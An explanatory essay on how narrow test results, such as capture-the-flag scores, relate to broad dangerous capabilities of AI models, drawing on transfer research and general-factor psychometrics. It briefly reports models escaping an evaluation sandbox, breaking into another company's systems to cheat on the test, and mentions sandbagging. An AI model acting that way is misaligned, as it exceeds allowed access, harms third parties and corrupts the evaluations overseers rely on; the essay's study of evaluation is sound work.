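# When success on narrow tasks predicts broad dangerous capability, and when it does not

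## What is inferred when a test result stands for a broader ability

Dangerous-capability evaluations test AI models for abilities that could do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. Developers and some government institutes run these tests before a model's release. Testers can't let a model attack a hospital to find out whether it is able to, so they mostly use smaller, safer tasks and infer from the results whether the model has the dangerous ability.

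In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that this Anthropic model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to retrieve a hidden string of text. No model could complete a task at that level before April 2025. An official who knew only this result would have to infer whether the model could break into a company's network and take it over. The tasks test "specific skills in isolation", as the institute wrote, while a real attack involves dozens of steps across many machines and can take human experts days or weeks.

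A puzzle of this sort is a narrow task, meaning one or more short, well-defined test items with a clear measure of success. The official wants to know about a broad capability, which is the ability to carry out a class of activities under realistic conditions, including conditions nobody has tested. A dangerous capability is a broad capability that could cause severe harm if someone used or released the model without safeguards. Difficulty alone does not make a skill dangerous. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a capability dangerous only if it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". For example, even if a model explains uranium enrichment perfectly, its user still lacks the necessary centrifuges.

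A capability threshold is the level of capability at which a developer or a law requires stronger safeguards. The evaluation group METR found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish how they define and assess theirs. A couple of companies rely heavily on benchmark scores, but most thresholds are written descriptions of what a model can do. At the time of METR's comparison, OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology was that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 could provide. No test item measures this directly, so someone has to decide which questions a model must answer correctly, and how many, to count as having reached the threshold.

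### Transfer, correlation and composition

The claim that skill at puzzles "carries over" to real attacks can mean three things, and people who disagree about it often have different meanings in mind.

Transfer occurs when training a model on task A makes it better at task B. To test for it, a developer has to train one copy of the model on A, leave another copy unchanged, and compare the two on B.

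Abilities A and B are correlated if, among many models or many people, those who are good at A tend to be good at B. Measuring this involves no training, only giving everyone both tests and comparing the rankings. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who doesn't care whether a worker can manipulate blocks, but uses a block test because the score may predict something that matters to the business. The employer need not believe that practice with blocks would improve anyone's work.

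Composition concerns whether a single system that can do A, B and C can also do the activity they make up. Evaluators cannot settle this by ranking models or running a training experiment. They have to watch the system attempt the whole activity, or argue that the list of parts is complete and that the system can combine them.

Two abilities can correlate across models without transfer, meaning that training on one does not improve the other. A developer that spends ten times as much on training will usually get a model that is better at both chess puzzles and contract law, but drilling the same model on chess would probably do very little for its contracts. Transfer can also occur without correlation. If every developer drills its models on task A until they all score 99%, their scores on A no longer differ and so cannot correlate with their scores on task B, even if the drilling is what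 made the models good at B.

Composition can fail even where the correlation is perfect. Imagine ten models that rank in the same order on the puzzles and on a realistic attack, with the best getting a third of the way through the attack. The puzzle scores predict which model gets furthest, but not whether any model can finish. Finishing takes abilities that isolated puzzles don't test, such as remembering which password opened which machine, or noticing four hours later that an early step went wrong. Composition can also underestimate an attacker who lacks one of the listed skills but may not need it, for instance because they can buy a stolen password instead of finding a flaw in the software.

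These distinctions matter in the documents that developers use to argue that a model is safe. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of such an argument for hacking. It divides the claim that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk into scenarios. In one, the model lets a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure as well as a trainee professional could. The evidence is the model's scores on capture-the-flag puzzles, which serve as proxy tasks for the scenario. The template first describes proxy tasks as tasks on which performance correlates with the capability of interest. Under a stricter condition given later, the proxies are adequate only if a model's failure on them implies that the scenario is of no concern.

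Even a strong correlation between success on the puzzles and success at the attack does not justify concluding "no concern" when a model fails the puzzles, because an unusual model could fail them and still carry out the attack. A safety argument has to rule out that possibility, so the puzzles must test something the attack requires. Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart's *Declare and Justify* (2024) states that success at the proxy must be necessary for success at the dangerous task, and that an alternative route the evaluators did not anticipate is enough to break the argument.

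### What a pass is worth and what a failure is worth

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have the broad capability, and that 90% of those 100 pass a narrow test, as do 40% of the other 900. Then 90 capable models and 360 others pass, so only 20% of the 450 models that pass have the capability. Of the 550 models that fail, 10 have the capability, or 1.8%.

So a pass raises the probability that the model has the capability from 10% to 20%, and a failure lowers it to 1.8%. Even after a pass, the model is four times as likely to lack the capability as to have it. If evaluators cleared every model that failed, about one in 55 of the cleared models would have the capability.

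The lopsidedness arises because nearly every model that can do the whole activity has the tested skill, while many models with the skill lack the other abilities the activity requires. Failing a test of a necessary skill is therefore good grounds for reassurance, while passing it is poor grounds for alarm, provided the testers got the model's full effort. This conclusion depends heavily on that condition and on the choice of test. In every row of this table, 10% of models have the capability, and the percentages in the first two columns of figures are assumptions.

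| Test | Capable models that pass | Other models that pass | Chance of the capability after a pass | Chance after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 90% | 40% | 20% | 1.8% |
| Strictly necessary skill, full effort | 100% | 40% | 22% | 0% |
| Same skill, weak prompting and tools | 60% | 40% | 14% | 6.9% |
| The whole activity from start to finish | 40% | 1% | 82% | 6.3% |

When testers prompt poorly, many capable models fail, so a failure barely lowers the probability that a model has the ability. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out the limiting case for red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If a procedure succeeds equally often against safe and unsafe models, its failure provides no information about whether a model is safe, however high its success rate. The value of a result as evidence depends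 on the gap between these two rates, and reports of test results usually include neither.

The asymmetry is reversed in the last row, which covers end-to-end tests, meaning tests of the entire activity. A pass is nearly conclusive evidence of the capability, because models that lack it almost never complete a whole attack. Failing is much less informative than it looks, because a single mistake at any stage can end the attempt.

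These probabilities also depend on the starting figure of 10%. If half of all models have the capability, a model that fails the original test still has a 14% chance of having it, and a model that passes has a 69% chance. Failing the same puzzles therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve and more of them are dangerous.

Testers seldom know the percentages needed for such a calculation. Measuring them directly would require a set of models whose broad capability was already known, and if testers had such a set, they would have less need for the narrow test.

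Psychologists faced this problem decades ago. They use the term construct validity for the degree to which a test measures the unobserved attribute, or construct, that its users take it to measure. If a trustworthy outside standard exists, researchers can check the scores against it. Cronbach and Meehl dealt with attributes that have no fully adequate standard, such as proneness to anxiety. For these, researchers have to build a case from many results, showing that the scores correlate with the things the theory predicts and not with those it rules out. AI tests often fall short of this. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that benchmarks with different capability labels, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often ranked the models about as similarly as benchmarks with the same label did. "Offensive cyber capability"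 is also a construct, and putting that label on a set of puzzles is weak evidence that they measure it.

A raw score reflects both the model and the test. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (Burden, 2024) illustrates this with mazes. The percentage of mazes that a system solves depends on which mazes the tester picked, and 80% may be a weak result if most of them were trivial. The size of the largest maze that the system can reliably solve, however, is a property of the system, and forecasters can use it to help predict whether the system will solve a new maze.

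### Why a score is a lower bound

Solving a task shows that a model can do it, but failing may mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not bring it out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) therefore concludes that tests set a lower bound on what a model can do and never an upper one. In its main example, from 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software memory flaws in one benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and a way of working, and it exploited 71% of the flaws at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. *Frontier Lag* (2026) calls a capability claim that leaves out the prompts, tools and effort behind it "really just a claim about a testing configuration".

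A limited budget can also make a test understate a model's ability. In its simulated network attacks, the AI Security Institute let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and performance was still rising when it reached that limit. A model might also pick up a missing skill while working, from examples or error messages, so narrowly failing each of several component tasks is less reassuring than it appears. And it might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of this, but models have since become better at telling a test from real use.

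In July 2026, a test produced evidence of an ability well outside the one it was designed to score. OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, as relayed by CSIS, they obtained information there that helped them cheat on the evaluation. Their scores would therefore not have measured what they could do.

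A pass that relies on stolen answers, or on answers that were in the training data, is no evidence of the skill being tested. Even without such answers, a pass sets a lower bound on ability only under conditions like those of the test. The AI Security Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview was "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended company networks to which someone had already given it access. The institute declined to say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the simulations had no active defenders.

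Barnett and Thiergart hold that a model's failure on a test is not, on its own, strong evidence that it lacks a capability. They allow an exception in principle when the concern is misuse by people, because testers then need only be better than the likely attackers at getting results out of the model, and may have advantages such as access to a version without safety training. They doubt that current testing meets even this standard. They see no equivalent exception for a model acting on its own account, because it might use abilities that no tester had found. Goemans and colleagues are more hopeful. They propose that testers keep improving the prompts, tools and additional training until the gains tail off, and set the threshold low enough to leave a margin for whatever they missed.

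The worked example is compatible with both positions. A failure lowered the probability to 1.8% only because 90% of capable models passed, and the test result is not evidence for that 90%. That figure has to come from knowing how hard the testers tried and how the tested skill relates to the activity.

There are three main views of how a test result relates to a broader ability. The first is that skills stay close to what the learner practised, so success on puzzles predicts success on similar puzzles and not much else. The second is that one general ability contributes to most test scores, so almost any demanding test helps predict performance on almost any demanding activity. The third is that prediction requires a list of the skills the dangerous activity needs, because a model that lacks one essential skill will fail however strong it is in the others.

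## The view that skills stay close to what was practised

Schools long taught Latin and geometry on the theory that hard study strengthens the whole mind, much as exercise strengthens a muscle. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function* (1901), the psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth tested how far the benefits of practice spread. They measured people's ability at one task, trained them on another until they had clearly improved, and then measured their ability at the first task again.

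In one experiment, people estimated the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. Over one to two thousand guesses, they became much more accurate. All but one person improved less on other shapes than on rectangles, and some did not improve on other shapes at all. In another experiment, people practised marking every printed word that contained both e and s. This did not make them equally good at noticing other letters.

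Thorndike and Woodworth even doubted that judging areas is a single skill. One person's typical error was 6.2 square centimetres for an area of 41 and 3.1 for an area of 42. In four of the six sets of results they examined, jumps like this between neighbouring sizes were too large and too common to be due to chance. They concluded that the mind is "a machine for making particular reactions to particular situations".

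Thorndike and Woodworth proposed that practice on one task helps with another only where the two share identical elements, such as an idea or a habit. For example, people who discover that they tend to underestimate areas can correct for it with any shape, and people who know what a 49-square-centimetre rectangle looks like can compare a triangle with it. Psychologists now call improvement on similar tasks near transfer and improvement on quite different tasks far transfer. If this explanation is right, near transfer should be common and far transfer rare.

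### Which elements do two tasks share?

The National Academies' *Transfer*, a review of research on training, points out a problem with this theory. If researchers observe transfer and then infer that the tasks must have had elements in common, their reasoning is circular. They also cannot reliably identify the common elements by looking at the tasks.

The review describes two experiments that show why. In the first, people checked sums such as A + 2 = C by counting forward through the alphabet. Over 12 sessions of nearly 500 problems each, the extra time they needed per counting step fell from 486 milliseconds to 45. When the experimenters switched to ten new letters, it rose nearly to its starting level. People had probably stopped counting and were remembering answers, which were useless for the new letters.

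In the second experiment, people who spoke both English and German said a sentence 12 times, each time as fast as they could, and got down to about two seconds. They then said its translation in the other language just as fast on the first try, even though the mouth movements were completely different. They were already fluent in the sounds of both languages, so practice had only made them more familiar with the meaning, which the two sentences shared.

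Kevin Singley and John Anderson dealt with the circularity in the 1980s by writing the elements down and making predictions from them. They taught people three text-editing programs in different orders, and wrote 107 if-then rules that could simulate editing in all three. Some rules applied to every program, some to two and some to only one. They predicted that people would learn a new program faster the more rules it shared with one they already knew. According to the National Academies, the data strongly supported this prediction.

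The fit was far from perfect, however. Two of the programs edited text line by line, and the third worked on a whole screen. Taatgen, in *The Nature and Transfer of Cognitive Skills* (2013), notes that the shared rules predicted 33% transfer between the line editors and the screen editor, while people showed 62%. Taatgen breaks the rules into smaller steps, such as moving or comparing a single piece of information, many of which are the same across tasks. This fits the editor data better and also allows for some transfer between tasks that look nothing alike. The amount of transfer the theory predicts therefore depends on how finely one divides the skill.

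Sometimes the shared element is a general principle. *Cognitive Psychology and Situated Learning* describes a 1908 experiment in which Charles Judd had boys throw darts at an underwater target. Water bends light, so the target was not where it appeared to be, and Judd explained this to half of the boys beforehand. At first the explanation made no significant difference, but when Judd changed the depth of the water, the boys who knew the principle adapted better. Thorndike could have replied that the principle was an element common to both depths. That seems fair, but his theory then does not rule out wide transfer for someone who has learned a sufficiently general principle.

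But people often fail to use principles they already know. Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak told people about a general who captures a fortress by splitting an army into small groups, because a large force would set off hidden explosives. They then asked how a surgeon could destroy a tumour with radiation without burning the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim many weak beams at the tumour from different directions. Few people thought of this unless the experimenters hinted that the story was relevant.

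### Chess masters' memory

Some of the best-known evidence for the view comes from studies of experts. In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) showed positions from the middle of real games, with about 25 pieces on the board, to a master, a strong club player and a beginner. After five seconds they covered the board and asked the players to reconstruct the position. The master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four.

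When Chase and Simon put the pieces on random squares, playing strength made no difference to recall, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done on real positions. This suggests that the master's advantage on real positions came neither from an exceptional memory nor from chess improving memory in general. Their explanation is that everyone's short-term memory holds only about five items, but a master who has seen thousands of games recognises familiar groups of four or five pieces and remembers each group as one item. A random board has few such groups.

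With three players and a handful of random boards, this experiment could easily have missed a small difference. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reviewed later experiments and found that strong players generally keep some advantage on random positions, though a much smaller one than on positions from real games. A random board will contain a few familiar groups of pieces by accident, which may explain the whole advantage.

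The National Academies describe a student who, after a huge amount of practice, could remember very long strings of digits. He did this partly by reading them as running times, so that 3591 became a mile in 3 minutes 59.1 seconds. When he was tested on letters, he could again remember only about seven.

### How far is "far"?

A century after Thorndike and Woodworth, psychologists still disagreed about whether far transfer occurs. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci argued in *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002) that the two sides were often comparing different things, because tasks can be far apart in some respects and close in others. Of the nine dimensions they listed, three describe what transfers: how specific or general the learned skill is, what change in performance the researcher measures, and how much the person has to remember unprompted. The other six describe the context: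 knowledge domain, physical setting, time elapsed, purpose, social setting and modality (for example, whether a task is written or spoken).

Suppose a student learns percentages in a maths lesson. Using them in chemistry that afternoon changes the knowledge domain but little else. When the student uses them ten years later to haggle over the price of a car, the arithmetic is the same, but the time, place, purpose, people involved and modality have all changed. The hint in the fortress experiment changed just one dimension, and it made transfer easier because people no longer had to realise for themselves that the story was relevant.

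Barnett and Ceci concluded that researchers should not try to estimate a single effect size for far transfer. They thought there was substantial evidence of transfer under some conditions, but that nobody had tested many of the conditions that matter most.

### Brain training

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) estimated such a figure for one large group of training programmes. Most of the studies concerned working memory, the ability to hold and use information over a few seconds. Trainers hoped that exercising it would also improve reasoning, attention and schoolwork.

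The analysis was a second-order meta-analysis, which pools the results of existing meta-analyses. It drew on 14 of them, with 332 samples and almost 22,000 participants. Model 1 covered the effect of working-memory training on other memory tasks, which counts as near transfer. Model 2 covered the effect of the same training on far-transfer measures such as reasoning, processing speed and language. Model 3 added the far-transfer effects of video games, music lessons, chess lessons and exergames, which combine physical exercise with mental tasks.

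The effect size is how much more the trained group improved than the comparison group, divided by the standard deviation of scores before training. An effect of 0.30 would move a person from the 50th percentile to about the 62nd.

| Model | Samples | All studies | Corrected for publication bias | Active comparison groups only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Working-memory training, near transfer | 99 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
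| 2. Working-memory training, far transfer | 119 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| 3. All programmes, far transfer | 233 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

Publication bias inflates the average effect because journals are more likely to publish positive results. An active comparison group controls for placebo effects by doing another demanding activity, so that its members also expect to improve. After adjusting for publication bias and placebo effects, about two thirds of the near transfer remained and the far transfer disappeared. Near transfer was largest in children without learning disabilities. Far-transfer results varied no more between programmes or age groups than would be expected by chance.

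When correcting for publication bias, Sala and colleagues generally chose the corrected estimate closest to zero if a statistical test gave no sign of a real effect. This choice tilts the result in the direction they expected, but it hardly matters here because the far-transfer effects with active comparison groups were only 0.03 and 0.04 before any correction. A more serious weakness is that some programmes have had few good trials. In the chess studies, for example, only three samples had an active comparison group.

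The size of near transfer also fits the theory of shared elements. Sala and Gobet's *Working memory training in typically developing children*, a separate meta-analysis of 41 studies, found that children improved on memory tasks in proportion to how similar those tasks were to the training task.

Many researchers in the field argue that cognitive training can't be judged as a whole because programmes differ and may have different effects. Gobet and Sala, in *Cognitive training*, reply that this is a hypothesis and that the data count against it. They cite a textbook demonstration with 30 invented studies of job satisfaction and commitment to an employer, in which a computer drew every correlation at random around a true value of 0.33. The correlations ranged from −0.10 to 0.56 and seemed to depend on workers' ages and the size of the organisation. A field with small samples will produce some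 striking successes and some failures even if every programme has the same effect.

This is a good answer to people who point to individual successful trials, but a weaker one to Barnett and Ceci, because the pooled studies cover only a small part of their range of conditions. Nearly all the programmes exercised a capacity instead of teaching a principle like Judd's, and the meta-analysis used only results measured immediately after training. Years of varied schooling seem to raise general test scores a little, as Sala and colleagues acknowledge. Their result is strong evidence that a few weeks or months of mental exercises do not improve general ability, but I don't think it settles much about other kinds of learning.

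### The dispute over music lessons

Sala and Gobet (2020), in *Cognitive and academic benefits of music training with children*, pooled 254 results from 54 studies of nearly 7,000 children. Music training raised scores on cognitive and academic tests by an average of 0.18 standard deviations, but by only 0.06 in studies where the comparison children did another activity. They concluded that the training had no true effect on these scores.

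Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, reanalysed the same data and objected to some of the comparisons. In several studies, the comparison group practised the sounds of language, and then both groups took a test on those sounds. This compared far transfer from music with near transfer from language training, so a difference of zero would be a good result for music. Removing 21 comparisons of this sort gave an effect of 0.21. They then dropped seven outlying results and the studies that had not tested children beforehand, which gave 0.23. Two other meta-analyses found 0.26 and 0.28.

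The objection to those 21 comparisons seems right. But the figure of 0.23 combines studies with active and passive comparison groups, so it may still include placebo effects. Bigand and Tillmann found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of study, though with so few good trials a real difference would be easy to miss. They call for better experiments before anyone concludes that music lessons cause the improvement. Music may well be an exception to the rule, but if so, it is a small one, and a teacher who knew that a child had taken lessons could infer very little about the child's mathematics.

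### What this implies for tests

On this view, an official who knows only a model's score on hacking puzzles can expect the model to solve other puzzles like them. To conclude anything about real attacks, the official needs evidence that they draw on the same elements, and the fact that both are called "hacking" is not such evidence. Thorndike and Woodworth made the same complaint about terms such as "attention to words", which they called "mythological, not real entities".

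One way to get such evidence is to list the steps of both tasks before comparing the results, as Singley and Anderson did. Another is to change one feature of the test and see how far the score falls, as Chase and Simon did by shuffling the chess pieces. Barnett and Ceci's dimensions suggest which features to change. A puzzle and an attack may require the same technical knowledge, but the attack lasts much longer, and only the puzzle is guaranteed to contain a flaw.

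Skills can also fail to transfer when the kind of response changes. The National Academies describe trainees who learned to recognise correct flight paths but got no better at producing them, and programming students who learned to work out what code did but not to write it. This is a reason to be cautious about using multiple-choice questions to test practical ability.

The view also limits what we can infer from a failure. If skills are as separate as Thorndike and Woodworth thought, a model that fails one kind of puzzle may still solve another that looks almost the same.

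All these experiments tested the effects of practice in people. They do not show that scores on different tests are unrelated. Thorndike and Woodworth believed something close to this, and cited unpublished work that found no correlation between spotting misspelled words and multiplying accurately. Later researchers found that people's scores on almost all mental tests correlate positively. The experiments also do not show how widely skills transfer in AI models, which are trained on far more material than any person could study.

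Sala and colleagues rely on the difference between transfer and correlation. Working memory correlates strongly with reasoning across people, so if the training had increased people's working memory, their reasoning should have improved too. It did not, and they infer that trainees had only become better at a certain type of memory task. They attribute excellence in several fields to high general ability, which helps a person learn everything faster. A memory test could therefore be a reasonable guide to people's reasoning but become misleading once they practise for it.

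## The view that one general ability runs through most scores

In 1904, three years after Thorndike and Woodworth published their experiments, the English psychologist Charles Spearman came close to the opposite conclusion. In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured*, he studied correlations instead of practice, comparing children's marks in different school subjects with one another and with their ability to tell musical pitches apart. At one preparatory school, marks in Classics correlated at 0.83 with marks in French and at 0.66 with pitch discrimination. The lowest of the 15 correlations, between pitch discrimination and music, was 0.40.

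Psychologists use the term positive manifold for the pattern in which scores on all the tests in a set correlate positively with one another. Some earlier researchers had looked for it and found little, which Spearman attributed to unreliable tests. A test that gives the same child a different score every day cannot correlate strongly with anything. Suppose two abilities truly correlate at 0.70, but the test of each has a reliability of only 0.50, meaning that it correlates at 0.50 with a repeat of itself. Random error then halves the observed correlation to 0.35.

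Spearman concluded that every intellectual task draws on one general ability, plus something specific to that task.

### Extracting a general factor

Here are invented correlations between four tests that a large group of people took.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Puzzles | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Arithmetic | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
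| Memory | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Suppose Spearman is right that the specific parts of the four tests are uncorrelated. Two tests can then correlate only through the general ability. A test's loading is its correlation with that ability, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

This lets us calculate the loadings from the table. Multiplying vocabulary's correlations with arithmetic and puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between arithmetic and puzzles, gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The loadings of arithmetic and puzzles cancel out, so 0.81 is the square of vocabulary's loading, and the loading itself is 0.9. Dividing each of vocabulary's correlations by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for arithmetic, 0.7 for puzzles and 0.6 for memory.

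The calculation did not use two of the correlations, so they can check the result. Arithmetic and memory should correlate at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and puzzles and memory at 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Both match the table. A single dimension, which statisticians call a general factor, therefore explains all six correlations.

Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the general factor accounts for. The four squares are 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36, which average 0.575, so the general factor accounts for 57.5% of the variation in the whole set.

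Real tables never fit this neatly. A computer looks for the loadings that best reproduce the correlations, and the researcher examines the differences that remain. If arithmetic and puzzles had correlated at 0.70 instead of 0.56, the two tests would probably share something besides the general ability, and a second factor might be needed. Researchers often keep only the factors that are larger than those they get from random numbers. This check, called parallel analysis, helps them avoid mistaking noise for a factor.

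Many AI studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the scores that captures the most variation. Unlike factor analysis, it does not set aside the variation specific to each test, so its percentages are higher and not directly comparable with those from factor analysis. On the invented table, it gives 67%, while factor analysis gives 57.5%.

### Two other ways to get the same table

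A general factor is a summary of correlations, which can arise without a general ability. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson used dice to generate test scores that had Spearman's pattern, although he had put no general factor into them. He proposed that the mind contains a huge number of small, independent "bonds", that each test draws on a random sample of them, and that any two tests correlate because their samples overlap.

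Suppose there are 10,000 bonds, of which vocabulary uses 8,100 and arithmetic uses 6,400. On average, the two will share 5,184 bonds. The expected correlation is 5,184 divided by 7,200 (the square root of 8,100 × 6,400), or 0.72. If puzzles use 4,900 bonds and memory uses 3,600, Thomson's theory reproduces every number in the table, so no analysis of the table could show whether he or Spearman was right.

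The other rival is mutualism. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, Han van der Maas and colleagues (2006) borrowed equations that ecologists use for species that help one another grow. In their model, abilities start out unrelated, but each one helps the others develop. For example, a child with a larger vocabulary learns more from reading, and that knowledge makes new words easier to learn.

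In a much simplified version with two abilities, each ability ends up at its own natural limit plus 0.3 times the level of the other. Even if the natural limits are uncorrelated across people, the final levels correlate at 2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.3²), or 0.55.

The theories differ about what training should do. On Spearman's theory, raising general ability would improve performance on every task. On Thomson's theory, practice on one task helps with another only through the bonds the two tasks share, which is close to what Thorndike believed. The failure of brain training to improve reasoning is therefore compatible with a strong general factor. It is harder to reconcile with mutualism, although that model describes development over years, and a few weeks of training might have effects too small to detect.

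All three theories, however, lead to the same forecast for someone who has taken only the vocabulary test. An official who wants only to predict a score, not to improve it, does not need to know which theory is right, as long as the next person resembles those in the table.

### Does the score predict anything except other tests?

The best-studied case is job performance. Frank Schmidt and John Hunter's *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (1998), a review of 85 years of research, put the correlation between general ability test scores and job performance at 0.51. This was the standard figure for a long time.

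The earlier estimate of the correlation between ability test scores and job performance included a large upward correction. Employers tend to hire applicants with high scores, so the people whose work they can observe differ less in ability than the applicants as a whole, and this shrinks the correlation. Paul Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* that earlier reviewers had corrected far too much. The reviewers had estimated the shrinkage from a minority of the studies and applied it to all of them, including studies that tested people already in the job, where there is usually little to correct. Sackett and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.31.

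Applicants who score two standard deviations above average are in about the top 2%. With a correlation of 0.51, about 88% of them would do better than the average worker. With 0.31, about 74% would. Half of all applicants would do so anyway, so even at the lower estimate the test is useful to an employer who hires many people, but it is a poor guide to how any one of them will perform. Tests of job-specific knowledge predicted performance better than the lower estimate, with a correlation of 0.40.

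Still, this result goes beyond the results in the previous section, because a test of about an hour, with questions that look nothing like the work, predicts to some extent how well people in very different occupations perform over months or years.

### The same pattern in language models

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) applied Spearman's method to the scores of 591 models on 12 tests, which ranged from school mathematics to medical knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. In people, the average correlation is about 0.45 to 0.50, and the general factor accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

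Part of this gap comes from measurement error. People get tired and distracted, while a model can answer ten thousand questions in a row. The model tests had a median reliability of 0.97, and Ilić and Gignac put the figure for human tests at perhaps 0.75 to 0.80 in practice. Correcting for unreliability with Spearman's method raises the human average to about 0.61 and the models' to 0.75, which closes a little under half of the gap.

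The choice of tests probably explains some of the remaining correlation between scores. Nine of the 12 tests came from a single collection of exam questions, and none involved spatial reasoning. Ilić and Gignac had expected to find four narrower abilities alongside the general one, like those psychologists find in people, but they found only one narrower ability, which combined knowledge and reading. Most of the models they tested were small by today's standards.

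Newer studies also find that a single dimension accounts for most of the variation in benchmark scores. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks. Parallel analysis supported a single factor, which accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading above 0.76. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) applied principal components analysis to scores from the same leaderboard and found that the first component accounted for 79% of the variation, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. The highest figure, 90%, comes from *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), which covers only 19 models and five benchmarks.

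| Source | Models | Tests | Share of variation | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% | Factor analysis |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | Factor analysis |
| Zhu | 96 (some are one model at different settings) | 12 | 79% | Principal components |
| *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* | 19 | 5 | 90% | Principal components |

The 90% is less impressive than it looks, because with only five tests the first component would account for at least 20% even if the tests were unrelated. At the low end, the first component in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* accounts for only about half of the variation. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, used a more varied set of benchmarks and had to estimate many missing scores. The exact share depends on the tests and the method, but in all these data sets one dimension accounts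 for much more of the variation than any other.

Epoch AI has also compared benchmarks pair by pair, using rank correlations, which measure how similarly two tests rank the models. The median was 0.73. Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* gives 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. (The full analysis swaps these figures in one place.) If skills transferred as little as Thorndike believed, the drop between categories should be much larger.

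These correlations are rough, since some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common. They also cover models released years apart, and newer models score higher on almost any test, so the correlation among the latest models may be lower.

### Predicting scores that nobody has measured

A high percentage in a factor analysis describes scores the researchers already have, but the official needs a forecast for a test the model has not taken, preferably one that resembles real-world activity.

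In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto reduced the scores of about 100 public models on standard benchmarks to a few principal components. Using the weaker models, they fitted a curve relating these components to performance as an agent, meaning a model that uses tools and takes many steps towards a goal. The curve predicted the performance of stronger models, including GPT-4, fairly accurately. The benchmarks consisted of ordinary questions and short programming problems, so the forecast used scores on tasks that did not require a model to act as an agent. Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous behaviour, later built forecasts on a similar idea. It first predicted a model's score on the main component from its release date or training compute, then converted this into an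 expected benchmark score.

The most widely used single scale is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe in detail. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ is the logistic curve, an S-shape that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, two units above 88%, and one unit below 27%. A benchmark with a steeper slope separates models within a narrower range of capability. With a slope of 3, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 95% and a model one unit below 5%.

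A computer estimates C, D and α together by finding the values that bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared through other models that were tested on the benchmarks of both. The current version of the index draws on 41 benchmarks and uses a different scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

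The formula gives each model only one number, so it can fit well only if models that are good at one thing tend to be good at the rest. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, Ho and colleagues found that the formula accounted for 81% of the variation on average. But they had fitted the numbers to those same scores, so this is a weak test.

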